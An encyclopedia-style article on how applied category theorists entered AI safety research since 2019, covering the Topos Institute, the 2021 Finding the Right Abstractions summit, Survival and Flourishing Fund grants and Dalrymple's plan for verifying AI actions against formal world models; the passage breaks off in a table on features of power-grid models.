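# Applied category theory in AI safety research and funding since 2019

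## Category theory, its applied community and the safety problems it was brought to

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they relate and combine, and mostly ignores what they consist of. Applied category theory is its use outside pure mathematics, mainly to describe how systems, processes and models fit together into larger ones. Since 2019 some of its researchers have turned to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. They did so at first with philanthropic grants and later with public money from the UK.

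The connection between category theory and AI safety rests on a fairly simple idea about composition and on a small group of people who mostly knew one another.

### Recipes as mathematics

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in 1945 to unify constructions from different areas of mathematics. Much applied work starts from a more everyday interpretation, in which a category is a collection of processes that can be carried out in sequence. Coecke and Paquette (2009) explain this interpretation in *Categories for the practising physicist*, using a kitchen as an example.

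A raw potato is one kind of thing, A, and a cooked potato is another, B. Boiling is a process f : A → B. Salting is a process g : B → C, where C is a spiced potato. Boiling and then salting gives a new process, g∘f : A → C, which mathematicians read from right to left. Leaving the potato alone is also a process.

A category has objects (the kinds of food) and, for each pair of objects, a set of morphisms (the processes that turn one into the other). If one morphism ends where another begins, the two have a composite. Every object has an identity morphism, which changes nothing when composed with another. The bracketing of composites doesn't matter, so h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f.

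Even this much rules out some mistakes. A cook can mash a cooked potato but not a raw one, so "take a raw potato, then mash it" is not a morphism. The mathematical physicist John Baez gives a similar example in Wolchover's (2026) column *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* When an epidemiologist types "35" into conventional software, the program does not record whether that means 35 dollars, 35 people or 35 doses of a drug.

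Cooks also do things at the same time. Let h be frying a carrot and k peppering it. Write A⊗D for "a raw potato and a raw carrot", and f⊗h for boiling the one while frying the other. "And then" and "while" now obey a joint law:

(g∘f) ⊗ (k∘h) = (g⊗k) ∘ (f⊗h)

On the left, one cook boils and salts the potato while another fries and peppers the carrot. On the right, both cooks do their first step and then both do their second, which produces the same dinner. A monoidal category is a category with a side-by-side operation ⊗ of this kind, a unit object that stands for "nothing", and a few laws, the main one being this equality.

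A string diagram records the whole recipe, with a wire for each object and a box for each morphism:

```
raw potato ───[ boil ]───[ salt ]─────┐
                                      [ mash ]─── meal
raw carrot ───[ fry  ]───[ pepper ]───┘
```

Reading the four boxes on the left row by row gives the left side of the equation, and reading them column by column gives the right side. Both sides are the same drawing, so the law doesn't have to be applied as a separate step. This is why category theorists treat such pictures as exact notation and calculate with them.

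A diagram can also express an argument. In *Seven Sketches in Compositionality*, a textbook for newcomers, the mathematicians Brendan Fong and David Spivak (2018) let each box stand for an inequality. Suppose three boxes stand for t ≤ v + w, w + u ≤ x + z, and v + x ≤ y. When they are wired together, the outer box stands for t + u ≤ y + z. Reading the diagram slice by slice gives the proof: t + u ≤ v + w + u ≤ v + x + z ≤ y + z. The outer inequality is therefore true if the inner ones are. Much of the later safety work aims to follow this pattern, establishing facts about the parts and using the way they are wired together to derive a fact about the whole.

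The rules for wires in a string diagram depend on what the diagram describes. In a diagram of a factory, a wire can end because leftovers can be thrown away, but in a chemical equation it can't. A wire can split in two if it carries information, which can be copied, but not if it carries butter. A modeller who chooses a category is therefore making a claim about the world, and that claim can be wrong.

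The remaining basic notion is the functor, a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and morphisms to morphisms. It preserves identities and composition, so F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f). In the kitchen example, one functor sends each food to the set of states it can be in (a raw potato may be dirty, clean or skinned) and each process to its effect on those states. Knowing what each step of a long recipe does is therefore enough to work out what the whole recipe does to a dirty potato. Fong and Spivak apply the same idea to databases. The layout of a database is a category, and its contents are a functor from that category to sets. A functor between two layouts lets an engineer prove in advance that data moved from one will fit into the other.

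Descriptions that work like this are compositional: the parts and the way they connect determine the whole. Many interesting properties are not compositional, and Fong and Spivak open their book with an example about three people and a disease. In one system the first person has contact with the second, and in another the second has contact with the third. The first person couldn't infect the third in either system alone, but could if the contacts were combined. Fong and Spivak call such surprises generative effects. They are a concern for safety because a danger can be absent from every part and present in the whole. At best, category theory helps a modeller say precisely which observations respect composition and which lose the detail that matters, but it doesn't remove the danger.

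### Open systems

*Categories* (Baez, 2022), a talk on collective intelligence, defined an open system as one that interacts with its environment, which is another open system, typically with matter, energy or information flowing in and out. Baez's example is a mobile phone, whose behaviour depends on what its surroundings do, which in turn depends partly on the phone. By contrast, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, runs deterministically from its initial state.

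Categories are well suited to describing open systems, which connect to one another through interfaces. An open system with interfaces x and y is a morphism F : x → y. Connecting it to another system G : y → z at the shared interface y gives G∘F : x → z. In a monoidal category, systems can also be placed side by side and have any number of interfaces. Baez and the physicist Blake Pollard applied this approach to chemistry, using a functor that turns a network of reactions, with its rates, into the differential equations that govern it. Joining two networks and then writing down the equations gives the same result as writing down the equations for each and then joining those. Capucci (2020) called open systems an "emerging paradigm" in *results on open systems*, a March 2020 post to the field's discussion server, with examples including circuits, games, dynamical systems and Petri nets (diagrams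 of how stocks of things turn into one another).

A theory of open systems would appeal to someone who thinks about agents because it describes an agent and its environment in the same mathematical terms and specifies how they are coupled. The two act on each other, so the behaviour of each makes sense only in light of the other's. The theory also covers groups, since several agents wired together form another open system. Baez tentatively suggested that there is no such thing as a single intelligent agent that interacts with no others.

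The framework describes how to connect open systems, such as rivers and thermostats, but by itself it doesn't define what would make one of them an agent. Baez also acknowledged that going from "let's invent math that describes open systems" to software for epidemiologists took 11 years, most of them spent on the mathematics.

### The applied community around 2019

Those 11 years began in 2011, when Baez publicly called for "green" mathematics that could describe the biosphere and climate. Around the same time, Baez asked Fong, then a student, to construct a category whose morphisms were open electrical circuits. Fong eventually developed a general method for building categories of open systems and presented it in a 2016 Oxford thesis. Spivak had come to applied category theory separately, through databases, and Bob Coecke through quantum mechanics.

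Discussions at a 2015 workshop at the US standards institute NIST led to a shared website for the field, and an annual conference began in 2018. In *Applied Category Theory 2018*, a post on a mathematics blog, Baez (2017) shared the organisers' announcement of the first conference, planned for 30 April to 4 May 2018 at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Its special tracks included "Cognition and AI". The organisers acknowledged that participants at an earlier workshop in Dagstuhl, Germany, had agreed that "people see category theorists only as reconstructing the things they knew already". They replied that restating known things in a common language is how knowledge moves between disciplines. In the comments, Baez argued that if good definitions make some theorems trivial, that is an advantage, because one gets further before reaching the hard ones.

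Both replies seem fair, but neither would satisfy an engineer who wants to know what the restatement makes possible. The same complaint applies to the safety work. Eight years later Matteo Capucci, by then a researcher on the British safety programme, told Wolchover that it was "a bit true" that nobody likes applied category theorists.

The Adjoint School, a training programme whose name is a pun on a category-theoretic term, runs alongside the conference. Early-career researchers read papers together online for some months, then meet in person to work on a problem with an established mentor. Baez (2017) announced in *The Adjoint School* that the first edition would start online in January 2018 and meet in Leiden from 23 to 27 April. In 2019 both events moved to Oxford, with the conference scheduled for 15–19 July and the school for 22–26 July (Applied Category Theory Conference, *ACT 2019*).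 At the school, Spivak offered a project on the mathematics of systems that change themselves in order to persist. Baez and Coecke (2020) recorded in *Applied Category Theory 2019* that the conference drew 70 submissions and about 150 participants that year. The conference has remained international, with its ninth edition in Tallinn in July 2026.

The school matters here mostly because of the people who took part in it. Its 2022 organisers included Sophie Libkind and David Jaz Myers (Baez, 2022, *Adjoint School 2022*), who both later worked on the British programme.

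*Seven Sketches* came out of the same circle. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research sponsored the work, and Baez taught an online course from the draft. Its last chapter opens under the heading "How can we prove our machine is safe?" and ends with safety proofs in temporal logic, a logic for statements about when things happen. The idea of using category theory to prove safety properties was therefore in print before AI safety funding reached the field.

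In October 2019, after ten months of preparation, Fong and Spivak incorporated the Topos Institute, a non-profit research institute with headquarters in Berkeley and, soon afterwards, a satellite office in Oxford. Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) gives its purpose as "shaping technology for public benefit" through what the founders call the sciences of integration and connection. Fong has since given a more practical reason for founding the institute to FreakTakes, a newsletter about how research organisations work. He said that university departments want breadth, so they rarely hire several people who would work together every day, and that academic careers don't reward maintaining software.

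By spring 2021 the Topos Institute had raised $1.6 million. Its research grants and contracts came from the Air Force office, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Foundational Questions Institute, and Cambridge Quantum Computing was a corporate sponsor. Its foundation funding suggests a link to AI safety. The funders Topos listed in this category included Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, both through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long Term Future Fund of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the foundation of the institute's chair, Ilyas Khan. The founding board also included Ed Kmett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI gave in-kind support to Spivak's programme on intelligence that arises from many interacting systems, and Topos was to host a summit on new foundations for AI safety in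 May 2021.

The institute was not founded as a safety organisation. Its other early projects were a search tool for mathematics and software for scientific models, including models of COVID-19.

### What agent foundations researchers wanted

MIRI's researchers wanted new mathematics for their work on agent foundations, which seeks mathematical definitions of agency, goals, abstraction and reasoning. These definitions are meant as a basis for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what existing mathematics lacked.

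Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, is a good model of Alexei. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment and can't hold a full model of it, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else. AIXI has none of these features, and it isn't computable, although the environments it considers are.

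An agent that reasons about its own source code can fail at a simple choice. Demski and Garrabrant offer such an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Suppose it proves "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". It then takes the 5, which makes the statement true, because "I take the 10" is false and a false premise implies anything. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. So, given enough time to search, the agent always finds the bad proof and takes the $5.

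In what they called an informal survey, Demski and Garrabrant described four open areas: choosing well, building models of a world larger than the modeller, trusting a successor smarter than oneself, and keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. The failures they described took time to formalize. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) were still working to state AIXI's failures rigorously and prove that they occur.

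Category theory seems to fit some of these problems better than others. An open system comes with an interface, and Emmy lacks a clean one, so a theory that models agents simply as open systems risks giving only a more elegant description of agents like Alexei. The fit looks better for two of Demski and Garrabrant's questions: how an agent could keep several models of the same world at different levels of detail and move between them, and what should become of its goals when it learns that its basic concepts were wrong. Both questions are about maps between models, a subject on which category theorists have a lot to say.

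One hope was for better mathematical definitions of agency, which would give an agent, its goals and its boundary with the world exact meanings that still hold when agents combine or change. MIRI and the Topos Institute came together because of this hope.

The other hope is to model the world around the AI. If experts could combine many separately built pieces into a sufficiently detailed formal model of a power grid, for example, they might prove that an AI system's actions keep the grid within acceptable limits. This is the aim of Safeguarded AI, the £59 million British programme that Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, called the most important one linking the two fields. The approach doesn't need a theory of what an agent is, but the model must be good enough for the proof to apply to the real grid.

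## The 2021 summit and the first safety grants

Applied category theorists and AI safety researchers met online over six mornings in May 2021 for a summit called Finding the Right Abstractions, hoping to develop better definitions of agency. The summit grew out of discussions between researchers at MIRI and the Topos Institute. The organisers were Spivak; Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, who had co-written *Embedded Agency*; and Andrew Critch, a mathematician at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley who had earlier worked at MIRI.

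Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, attended as the summit's recorder. His *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* lists the organisers' three goals. They wanted to bring the category theory and AI safety communities together around human flourishing and existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), to help each field better understand how the other thought about these topics, and to identify possible collaborations. On the event's web page, Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), the hosts described a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many people in AI safety felt that they lacked good ones. The hammer and nail image is usually a warning against applying a familiar tool to problems it doesn't suit, and the summit gave some grounds for that concern.

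The sessions ran for three hours each Tuesday and Wednesday for three weeks, in a video-calling space where participants moved avatars around a map and talked to whoever was nearby. Each day had at most three lectures of 20 or 40 minutes. On one occasion, a small group kept talking for more than five hours after the last lecture. As preparation, the organisers offered introductory videos by Spivak and a recorded conversation about where category theory might help with AI safety. The speakers were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who already supported Topos, and David Dalrymple, who later became the first director of the Safeguarded AI programme.

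### The lectures

Fourteen people lectured, roughly half from each field. Automation may put many features of the world under the control of non-human decision-making processes, and Critch asked what philosophy people would want those processes to have and how long people had to choose it. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed truthful AI as a target and thought the bottleneck was a missing abstraction, a usable account of truth. Stuart Armstrong presented a category of "generalised models", designed to handle the many models that leave a great deal unspecified, and connected it to Cartesian frames, Garrabrant's earlier formalism for agents. Kristjan Korjus gave what was probably the most practical talk, on Pactum AI's software for negotiating contracts. A client describes the possible contracts and how much each is worth, and the program makes counteroffers that are worth the same to the client but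 differ from one another as much as possible.

Garrabrant lectured on finite factored sets, a new approach to inferring causes from data. The usual approach, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, starts from a given list of variables and infers which of them directly affect which others. An agent that has to form its own concepts has no such list. Garrabrant therefore starts from a set of possible situations and asks how to factor it. A factorization is a collection of ways to divide up the set such that choosing one part from each division always picks out exactly one element, as choosing a row and a column picks out one square of a chessboard.

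A small example shows how this can help. Suppose an engineer records faults and alarms in a machine over 1,000 days:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 180 days | 20 days |
| No fault | 80 days | 720 days |

Faults and alarms are clearly correlated, but the engineer can't tell from the correlation alone which comes first. A third variable can record whether the alarm was wrong, meaning it sounded without a fault or stayed silent during one. It was wrong on 20 of the 200 days with a fault and on 80 of the 800 days without, which is 10% in both cases. Being wrong is therefore independent of the fault but not of the alarm, which was wrong on 31% of the days when it sounded and only 3% of the days when it didn't.

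In Garrabrant's theory, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Independent variables have no factors in common in their histories, and one variable comes before another if its history is a proper part of the other's. Anyone who knows whether the alarm sounded and whether it was wrong can work out whether there was a fault, so the fault's history lies within the combined histories of the alarm and the error. It shares no factors with the error's history, so it lies entirely within the alarm's. By the same reasoning, the error's history also lies within the alarm's. The alarm's history therefore contains factors that the fault's does not, which means the fault comes before the alarm.

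The argument assumes that the two 10% figures reflect how the machine works and aren't a coincidence. If so, the engineer has inferred a direction in time from a table of counts. Hirsh summed up the lesson as paying attention to "how you've chopped up the world". The theory also connects to category theory, which treats sums and products as mirror images. Dividing a set into parts presents it as a sum, and factoring it presents it as a product.

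John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed that people's everyday concepts come from abstraction, which keeps the information that is relevant "far away". For example, the gas in a container affects distant things mostly through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, and hardly at all through the position of any one molecule. Wentworth argued that alien minds given similar data would probably arrive at most of the abstractions humans use day to day. If this is true, it would be good news for alignment, because an AI would tend to have the concepts people use to state their goals.

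Among the category theorists, David Jaz Myers compared three attitudes to models. In what Myers called fixed realism, there is one model and reality is whatever it contains. In covariant realism, there are many equivalent models, and what is real is what stays the same across them. In local realism, the models aren't equivalent, and the theory has to include a rule for handling disagreement. Sheaf theory, which studies how local descriptions fit together where they overlap, provides the mathematics for this. In a drawing of an impossible staircase, for example, each flight could be built and joins its neighbours correctly, but the whole staircase could not be built. An agent's partial models of its surroundings could likewise agree where they overlap but fail to form a consistent whole.

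Sophie Libkind described two ways for dynamical systems to interact. Machines interact when the output of one becomes the input of another. Resource sharers interact by altering something they have in common, such as the prey that two predators hunt. Libkind conjectured that a "thing" is a system that interacts with other things in mostly machine-like ways. The conjecture relates to the problem of Emmy, the agent with no clean boundary between herself and her world, but it still needs a good deal of work because "mostly" is imprecise.

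Baez's talk on open systems was part of the same programme. Evan Patterson introduced categorical logic as a toolkit for building custom logics, Alexander Oldenziel spoke on the geometry of machine learning, and Toby St. Clere Smithe outlined "statistical games", a mathematical account of agents that learn and act. Valeria de Paiva, who presented a categorical treatment of problems and solutions, began by questioning the summit's title, asking what these abstractions were abstractions of, what they were right for, and how anyone would know.

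Spivak's lecture was the furthest from the usual concerns of AI safety. Many safety researchers model an agent as something that maximizes a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Spivak (2021), in *Cultivating Strategies*, objected that such a function must be defined on a space of possibilities, and that the interesting part is the shape of this space and how it forms. A child builds such a space by interacting with parents, village and world, and a theory that starts by assigning numbers to a finished space leaves out that process. The objection seems a good one, and it is close to Demski and Garrabrant's question of what should happen to an agent's goals when its basic concepts turn out to be wrong.

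Spivak suggested replacing utility with the idea that an agent might be "the cultivation of strategies for entropy dissipation". Living things use up sources of energy, and they use some of that energy to organise themselves to do it again. Genes, skills and scientific theories are all strategies in this sense. Spivak acknowledged that he did not yet have a mathematical definition of the idea or an account of what drives it. He expected AI to arrive as a collective intelligence running through human activity, more than as a single machine with desires. He said "I don't want to control AI" to an audience that included several people working on how to keep control of it.

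### What the recorder heard

Between lectures, Hirsh moved from group to group and noticed a pattern. Someone from AI safety would ask a question or suggest an approach, and someone else, often a category theorist, would respond by taking apart the concept the question relied on.

Hirsh gave condensed versions of what he overheard. In one, a safety researcher wants to build truthful AI, and a category theorist asks what truth is, given that every model adds things that aren't in the world. The researcher objects that some models are wrong, since the earth isn't flat. The category theorist agrees that some models are better than others but says that none is true. In another exchange, a researcher who wants to control AI is asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. A third researcher worries about a powerful machine with the wrong goal,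 and a category theorist wonders whether a large profit-maximizing corporation is already one.

These questions are serious. The thermostat question also appears in Spivak's slides, and a theory of open systems does treat the room and the thermostat as acting on each other. But the question leaves out the person who sets the dial, and the safety researcher is asking about that person. Someone who wants the room at 20 degrees can accept that the influence runs both ways and still need to know how to reach that temperature.

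Hirsh said that he sympathised philosophically with the category theorists, but he could see that it was frustrating "to be heckled in this way" while working on an important problem. In most of the conversations he witnessed, he heard no explicit attempt by the category theorists to move from questioning the concepts to offering tools. This is one person's impression, and he left out private conversations at the organisers' request. But he was a category theorist writing for the institute that hosted the event, so he had little reason to exaggerate this failing.

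Hirsh defended the category theorists with two examples from the history of mathematics. Bertrand Russell showed that not every description can define a set, because the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would have to both contain itself and not contain itself. Mathematicians responded by specifying which ways of building sets are allowed. The Banach–Tarski paradox, in which one ball is cut into pieces that form two balls of the same size, depends on pieces too irregular to have a volume. The standard response is to specify which sets can be measured. Hirsh argued that in each case mathematicians replaced an assumption that was supposed to hold everywhere with a structure that served the same purpose. He thought the category theorists were asking for the same treatment of truth, intelligence and control.

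The comparison is fair but sets a demanding standard, because the repairs to set theory and measurement gave mathematicians axioms they could use. Hirsh offered four of the lectures as examples of the approach. Spivak's gave intuitions, Baez's a general language, and Smithe's a broad description of an agent. Only the lecture by Garrabrant, who had come from the safety side, replaced the contested assumption of a fixed list of variables with definitions that yield new inferences.

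Hirsh concluded that the gap between the fields showed how much their researchers had needed to meet. He suggested another summit, Testing the Right Abstractions, where people from both fields would apply some of the abstractions together and see whether any worked. That seems the right remedy, since working on a shared problem would have required both sides to say what would count as an answer. Some participants later worked on safety more directly. Myers and Libkind joined the British programme that Dalrymple directed. Their task there was to model an AI system's surroundings, and they no longer needed to define agency first.

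### Who paid

The Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism grant-maker focused on existential risk, paid for the summit. Spivak said the donation was $50,000, which was small relative to the fund's spending. The fund spent $1.4 million in 2020, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. The grants it announced that May also included $35,000 for Wentworth's independent work.

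Much larger sums reached Topos through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises the evaluation of applications and recommends grants for wealthy donors to make. Critch set up the fund with Tallinn's support, and it began in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. The table lists the grants the fund recommended for Topos.

| Round | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
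| Late 2019 | Tallinn | $150,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2020 | Tallinn | $151,000 | Conditional support |
| Second half of 2020 | Jed McCaleb | $144,000 | Conditional support |
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn | $450,000 | General support |
| First half of 2022 | Tallinn | $397,000 | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Tallinn | $653,000 | General support |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn | $69,000 | General support |
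| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn | $4,000 | General support |
| 2024, main round | Tallinn | $213,000 | General support |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | Tallinn | $100,000 | General support |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | Tallinn | $300,000 | Development of CatColab, modelling software |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $200,000, plus up to $20,000 in matching funds | General support |
| 2026 | Tallinn | $6,000, plus up to $418,000 in matching funds | General support |
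| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $219,000 | General support |

The recommended grants total $3,056,000, plus up to $438,000 that depends on Topos raising money elsewhere. A few may never have been paid. The grant from late 2019 appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) but not in the fund's main list, which for that round includes only money from the fund's own account.

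The first grant came from a donor known for his concern about AI risk, soon after Fong and Spivak incorporated Topos in October 2019 and well over a year before the summit. The six people who evaluated applications in that round included Critch and Oliver Habryka, who by May 2021 was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. The grant and the summit thus came out of a small network in which the same person could organise a summit and help to assess its host. The fund that ran the round doesn't publish which evaluator favoured which applicant, so its announcements don't show whether Critch or Habryka argued for Topos.

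By spring 2021, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $445,000 for Topos. If its donors had paid all of that by then, they had supplied a little over a quarter of the $1.6 million Topos had raised. The recommendations peaked in 2022 at just over $1 million, and in the second half of that year only two organisations on the fund's list received more than Topos. The recommendations fell to $73,000 in 2023, when Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme whose largest donor was Tallinn, was considering many of the same applicants. The fund adjusted its figures to account for Lightspeed's awards, so the $4,000 may understate what Topos received.

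### How the S-process chooses

The fund makes most of its recommendations through the S-process, short for "simulation process". Each evaluator, or recommender, draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has already received. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing the value of deferring to each. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the donor can make final adjustments.

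This differs from taking an average. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two recommenders each direct half of the money. Ana rates the next dollar to a mathematics institute at 10, to a policy group at 6 and to a biology laboratory at 0. Ben rates the laboratory at 10, the policy group at 6 and the institute at 0. The policy group has the highest average rating, at 6, while the other two average 5. But Ana's share goes to the institute and Ben's to the laboratory. The policy group gets nothing until one of them has received so much that its recommender rates the next dollar below 6.

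The fund intends this effect and says that its system tends to favour things at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that everyone is excited to fund. In 2019, a recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the donor could still make the grant privately. By 2024, recommenders who disagreed with a grant could instead have an asterisk put beside it.

Topos benefited from this design in 2024. That round had six recommenders in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track, and the software also simulated an average recommender that weighted all twelve equally. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that Topos's whole $213,000 came from the Freedom Track, with nothing from the other two tracks or the simulated recommender. Topos had already received $120,000 of the sum as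 an advance, which the fund calls a speculation grant. MIRI and the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, who works on agent foundations, also got all of their recommended money from the Freedom Track. Nobody put an asterisk beside Topos, so the Main Track's recommenders may not have objected to the institute and may simply have preferred other uses of the money.

### What general support shows

Most of these grants were for general support, so Topos could spend them on anything, including epidemiology, databases or salaries. The fund's donors also support work that has little to do with AI. In 2022, Tallinn's recommended grants included $20,000 for the general support of a cave exploration society. An unsigned spreadsheet of the 2024 round lists the guessed topic for Topos as "AI or other?". That uncertainty seems reasonable, and it makes any claim that $3 million went into categorical AI safety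 hard to defend.

The grants aren't judgments of the mathematics either. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025, discussed a different mathematical programme, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of intelligent agents, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). Mowshowitz thought the work worth continuing "even if the progress isn't what one might hope", and regretted having no time to study such theoretical questions. A recommender with dozens of applications to read has to rely largely on people's reputations and a general sense that the work could matter.

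Even changes in the size of Topos's grants are hard to interpret. Because the curves measure the value of each additional dollar, a recommender who admires an institute should give it less once others fund its work. A fall in Topos's grants could mean that recommenders were disappointed or that Topos had found other money, as it did when British public funding arrived.

The fund recommended money for Topos every year from 2019 to 2026. The membership of its panels kept changing over that time, so the support probably didn't depend on a single enthusiast. By 2026 the fund was also supporting the wider field, recommending $30,000 for the annual applied category theory conference.

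The $300,000 for CatColab, a tool for building formal models of the world, is the only grant in the table tied to a named project, so it is better evidence than the others of what a funder wanted. It came from the fund's Initiative Committee, which acts on its own initiative and needs no application, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The fund therefore singled out Topos's software for modelling an AI's surroundings rather than the theory of agency that the summit had set out to find.

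## Why formal world models were thought to need category theory

The case for bringing category theory into AI safety came mostly from David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. He argued that people could make a powerful AI safe by checking its plans against an explicit mathematical model of the world. He also argued that such a model would have to cover so many kinds of science that only category theory could combine them. The first claim could be right even if the second is wrong.

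### A plan with a model at its centre

In late 2022, Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* outlined a plan for an AI system that could end the period in which advanced AI threatens a catastrophe, without posing a worse threat itself. The plan separates jobs that a single trained network might otherwise do. One part would model the world and record what people want, another would use the model to make plans, and a third would carry them out.

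The name comes from Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*. Drexler observed that building a factory or developing a drug requires coordinating many skills over time. He saw little to gain from merging planning, decisions, performance and auditing into "a single opaque process".

In Dalrymple's version, AI services would draft a formal model of the relevant science, and people would review it roughly as programmers review one another's code. Other services would help people express their wishes in the model's terms. A learning algorithm would then search for a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and a separate program would try to prove that the policy is safe in the model. Representatives of the public would decide whether to deploy the policy.

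The plan depends on four hypotheses. The first, scientific sufficiency, is that people can build and understand a model that covers enough of the world accurately enough. The second, deontic sufficiency, is that some list of understandable conditions is enough to rule out a catastrophe. The third is that a program can prove useful bounds on what a policy will do in the model, and the fourth is that designers can limit how long a system pursues its goals. Dalrymple expected that if any of these failed, people would notice before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Early detection seems least certain for scientific sufficiency, because a model that omits a danger may appear accurate until that danger occurs.

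In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie explain deontic sufficiency with one of Dalrymple's examples. Someone who knows nothing about music can still be confident that a concert won't damage their hearing if the sound stays below 80 decibels. In the same way, a short list of limits might prevent disaster without capturing everything people value.

A formal world model has to represent both uncertainty that a forecaster can put a probability on, such as whether the wind will drop tomorrow, and uncertainty that nobody can reliably quantify, such as whether a saboteur will attack a substation. Dalrymple proposed representing both with credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that also contain every mixture of their members. A plan has to be acceptable under every distribution in the set.

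Suppose that a town loses power only if its power station fails and a saboteur has cut the cable to the next town. The station has a 1% to 3% chance of failing, and nobody knows how likely the sabotage is. The chance of a blackout could be anything from 0 to 3%. A checker that uses the worst case can certify that this chance is at most 5%, but not that it is at most 1%, without anyone having to guess what the saboteur will do.

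Category theory played only a small part in the 2022 plan. Researchers had rediscovered credal sets many times under different names, and each version had its own peculiarities. Dalrymple credited category theory with separating the essential ideas from those peculiarities.

A reader who summarised part of the plan in a comment on the post identified much of the difficulty as choosing a set of models wide enough that any harmful policy fails in at least one of them, but narrow enough that some useful policy succeeds in all of them. The reader added that if this can work at all, a much smaller example should show it, and that Dalrymple seemed to agree.

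### What a proof of safety proves

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) placed the plan in a wider family of approaches. The paper has 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Each approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the model.

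If an AI system controls a large battery on a power grid, a verifier without a world model can check only the commands that the system issues, for example that it never orders the battery to discharge at more than 10 megawatts. The grid's customers care about the effects of those commands, such as whether the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The frequency also depends on everything else connected to the grid, so proving that it will stay in that range requires a model of the grid. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks each proposed command regardless of how the system arrived at it.

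The proof still applies only to the modelled grid, not the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the policy provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, then the policy will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose engineers believe that the probability of their grid model going wrong is at most 1 in 10,000 in any hour. With a flawless proof, they can be at least 98% confident in the battery's controller for a week. Over a year of 8,760 hours, that minimum falls to 42%. Improving the proof can't raise either number. The engineers could improve the model, or they could deploy the controller for short periods and verify it again each time, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. The 1 in 10,000 figure is also the engineers' judgement about reality, which no proof supports.

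A model can be reliable without being exact. It is sound if it allows for everything the real system might do, even if it also allows for things that never happen. If a cable never gets hotter than 60 degrees, a model that says it will stay below 70 is sound but imprecise, while one that predicts exactly 50 degrees is wrong despite its precision. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read is at level 1, a model that experts have fully audited is at level 3, and one proved to be a sound simplification of physics is at level 4.

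### Eight demands and a power grid

Dalrymple and Owen Lynch, an applied category theorist, had already asked what kind of mathematics could support such models. *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (2023), which they posted on the Topos Institute's website, lists eight features that full models of complex systems often need. A power grid has all eight, and one application they had in mind was deciding when to start power stations and when to charge storage.

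| Feature | In a model of a power grid |
|---|---|
| Several disciplines | The model has to combine electrical engineering, meteorology and economics. |
| Openness | The grid exchanges power with neighbouring grids, which affect the model's predictions but lie outside it. |
| Continuous time | Running the model forward for 10 minutes and then for 20 more has to be compatible with running it for 30. |
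| Continuous space | Wind speed varies from point to point, so describing it fully takes infinitely many numbers. |
| Chance | Passing clouds make the output of solar farms fluctuate at random. |
| Unknown probabilities | Nobody can put a precise probability on a saboteur's next move. |
| Partiality | A calculation may never finish, or may reject its inputs as inconsistent, and the model has to represent this. |
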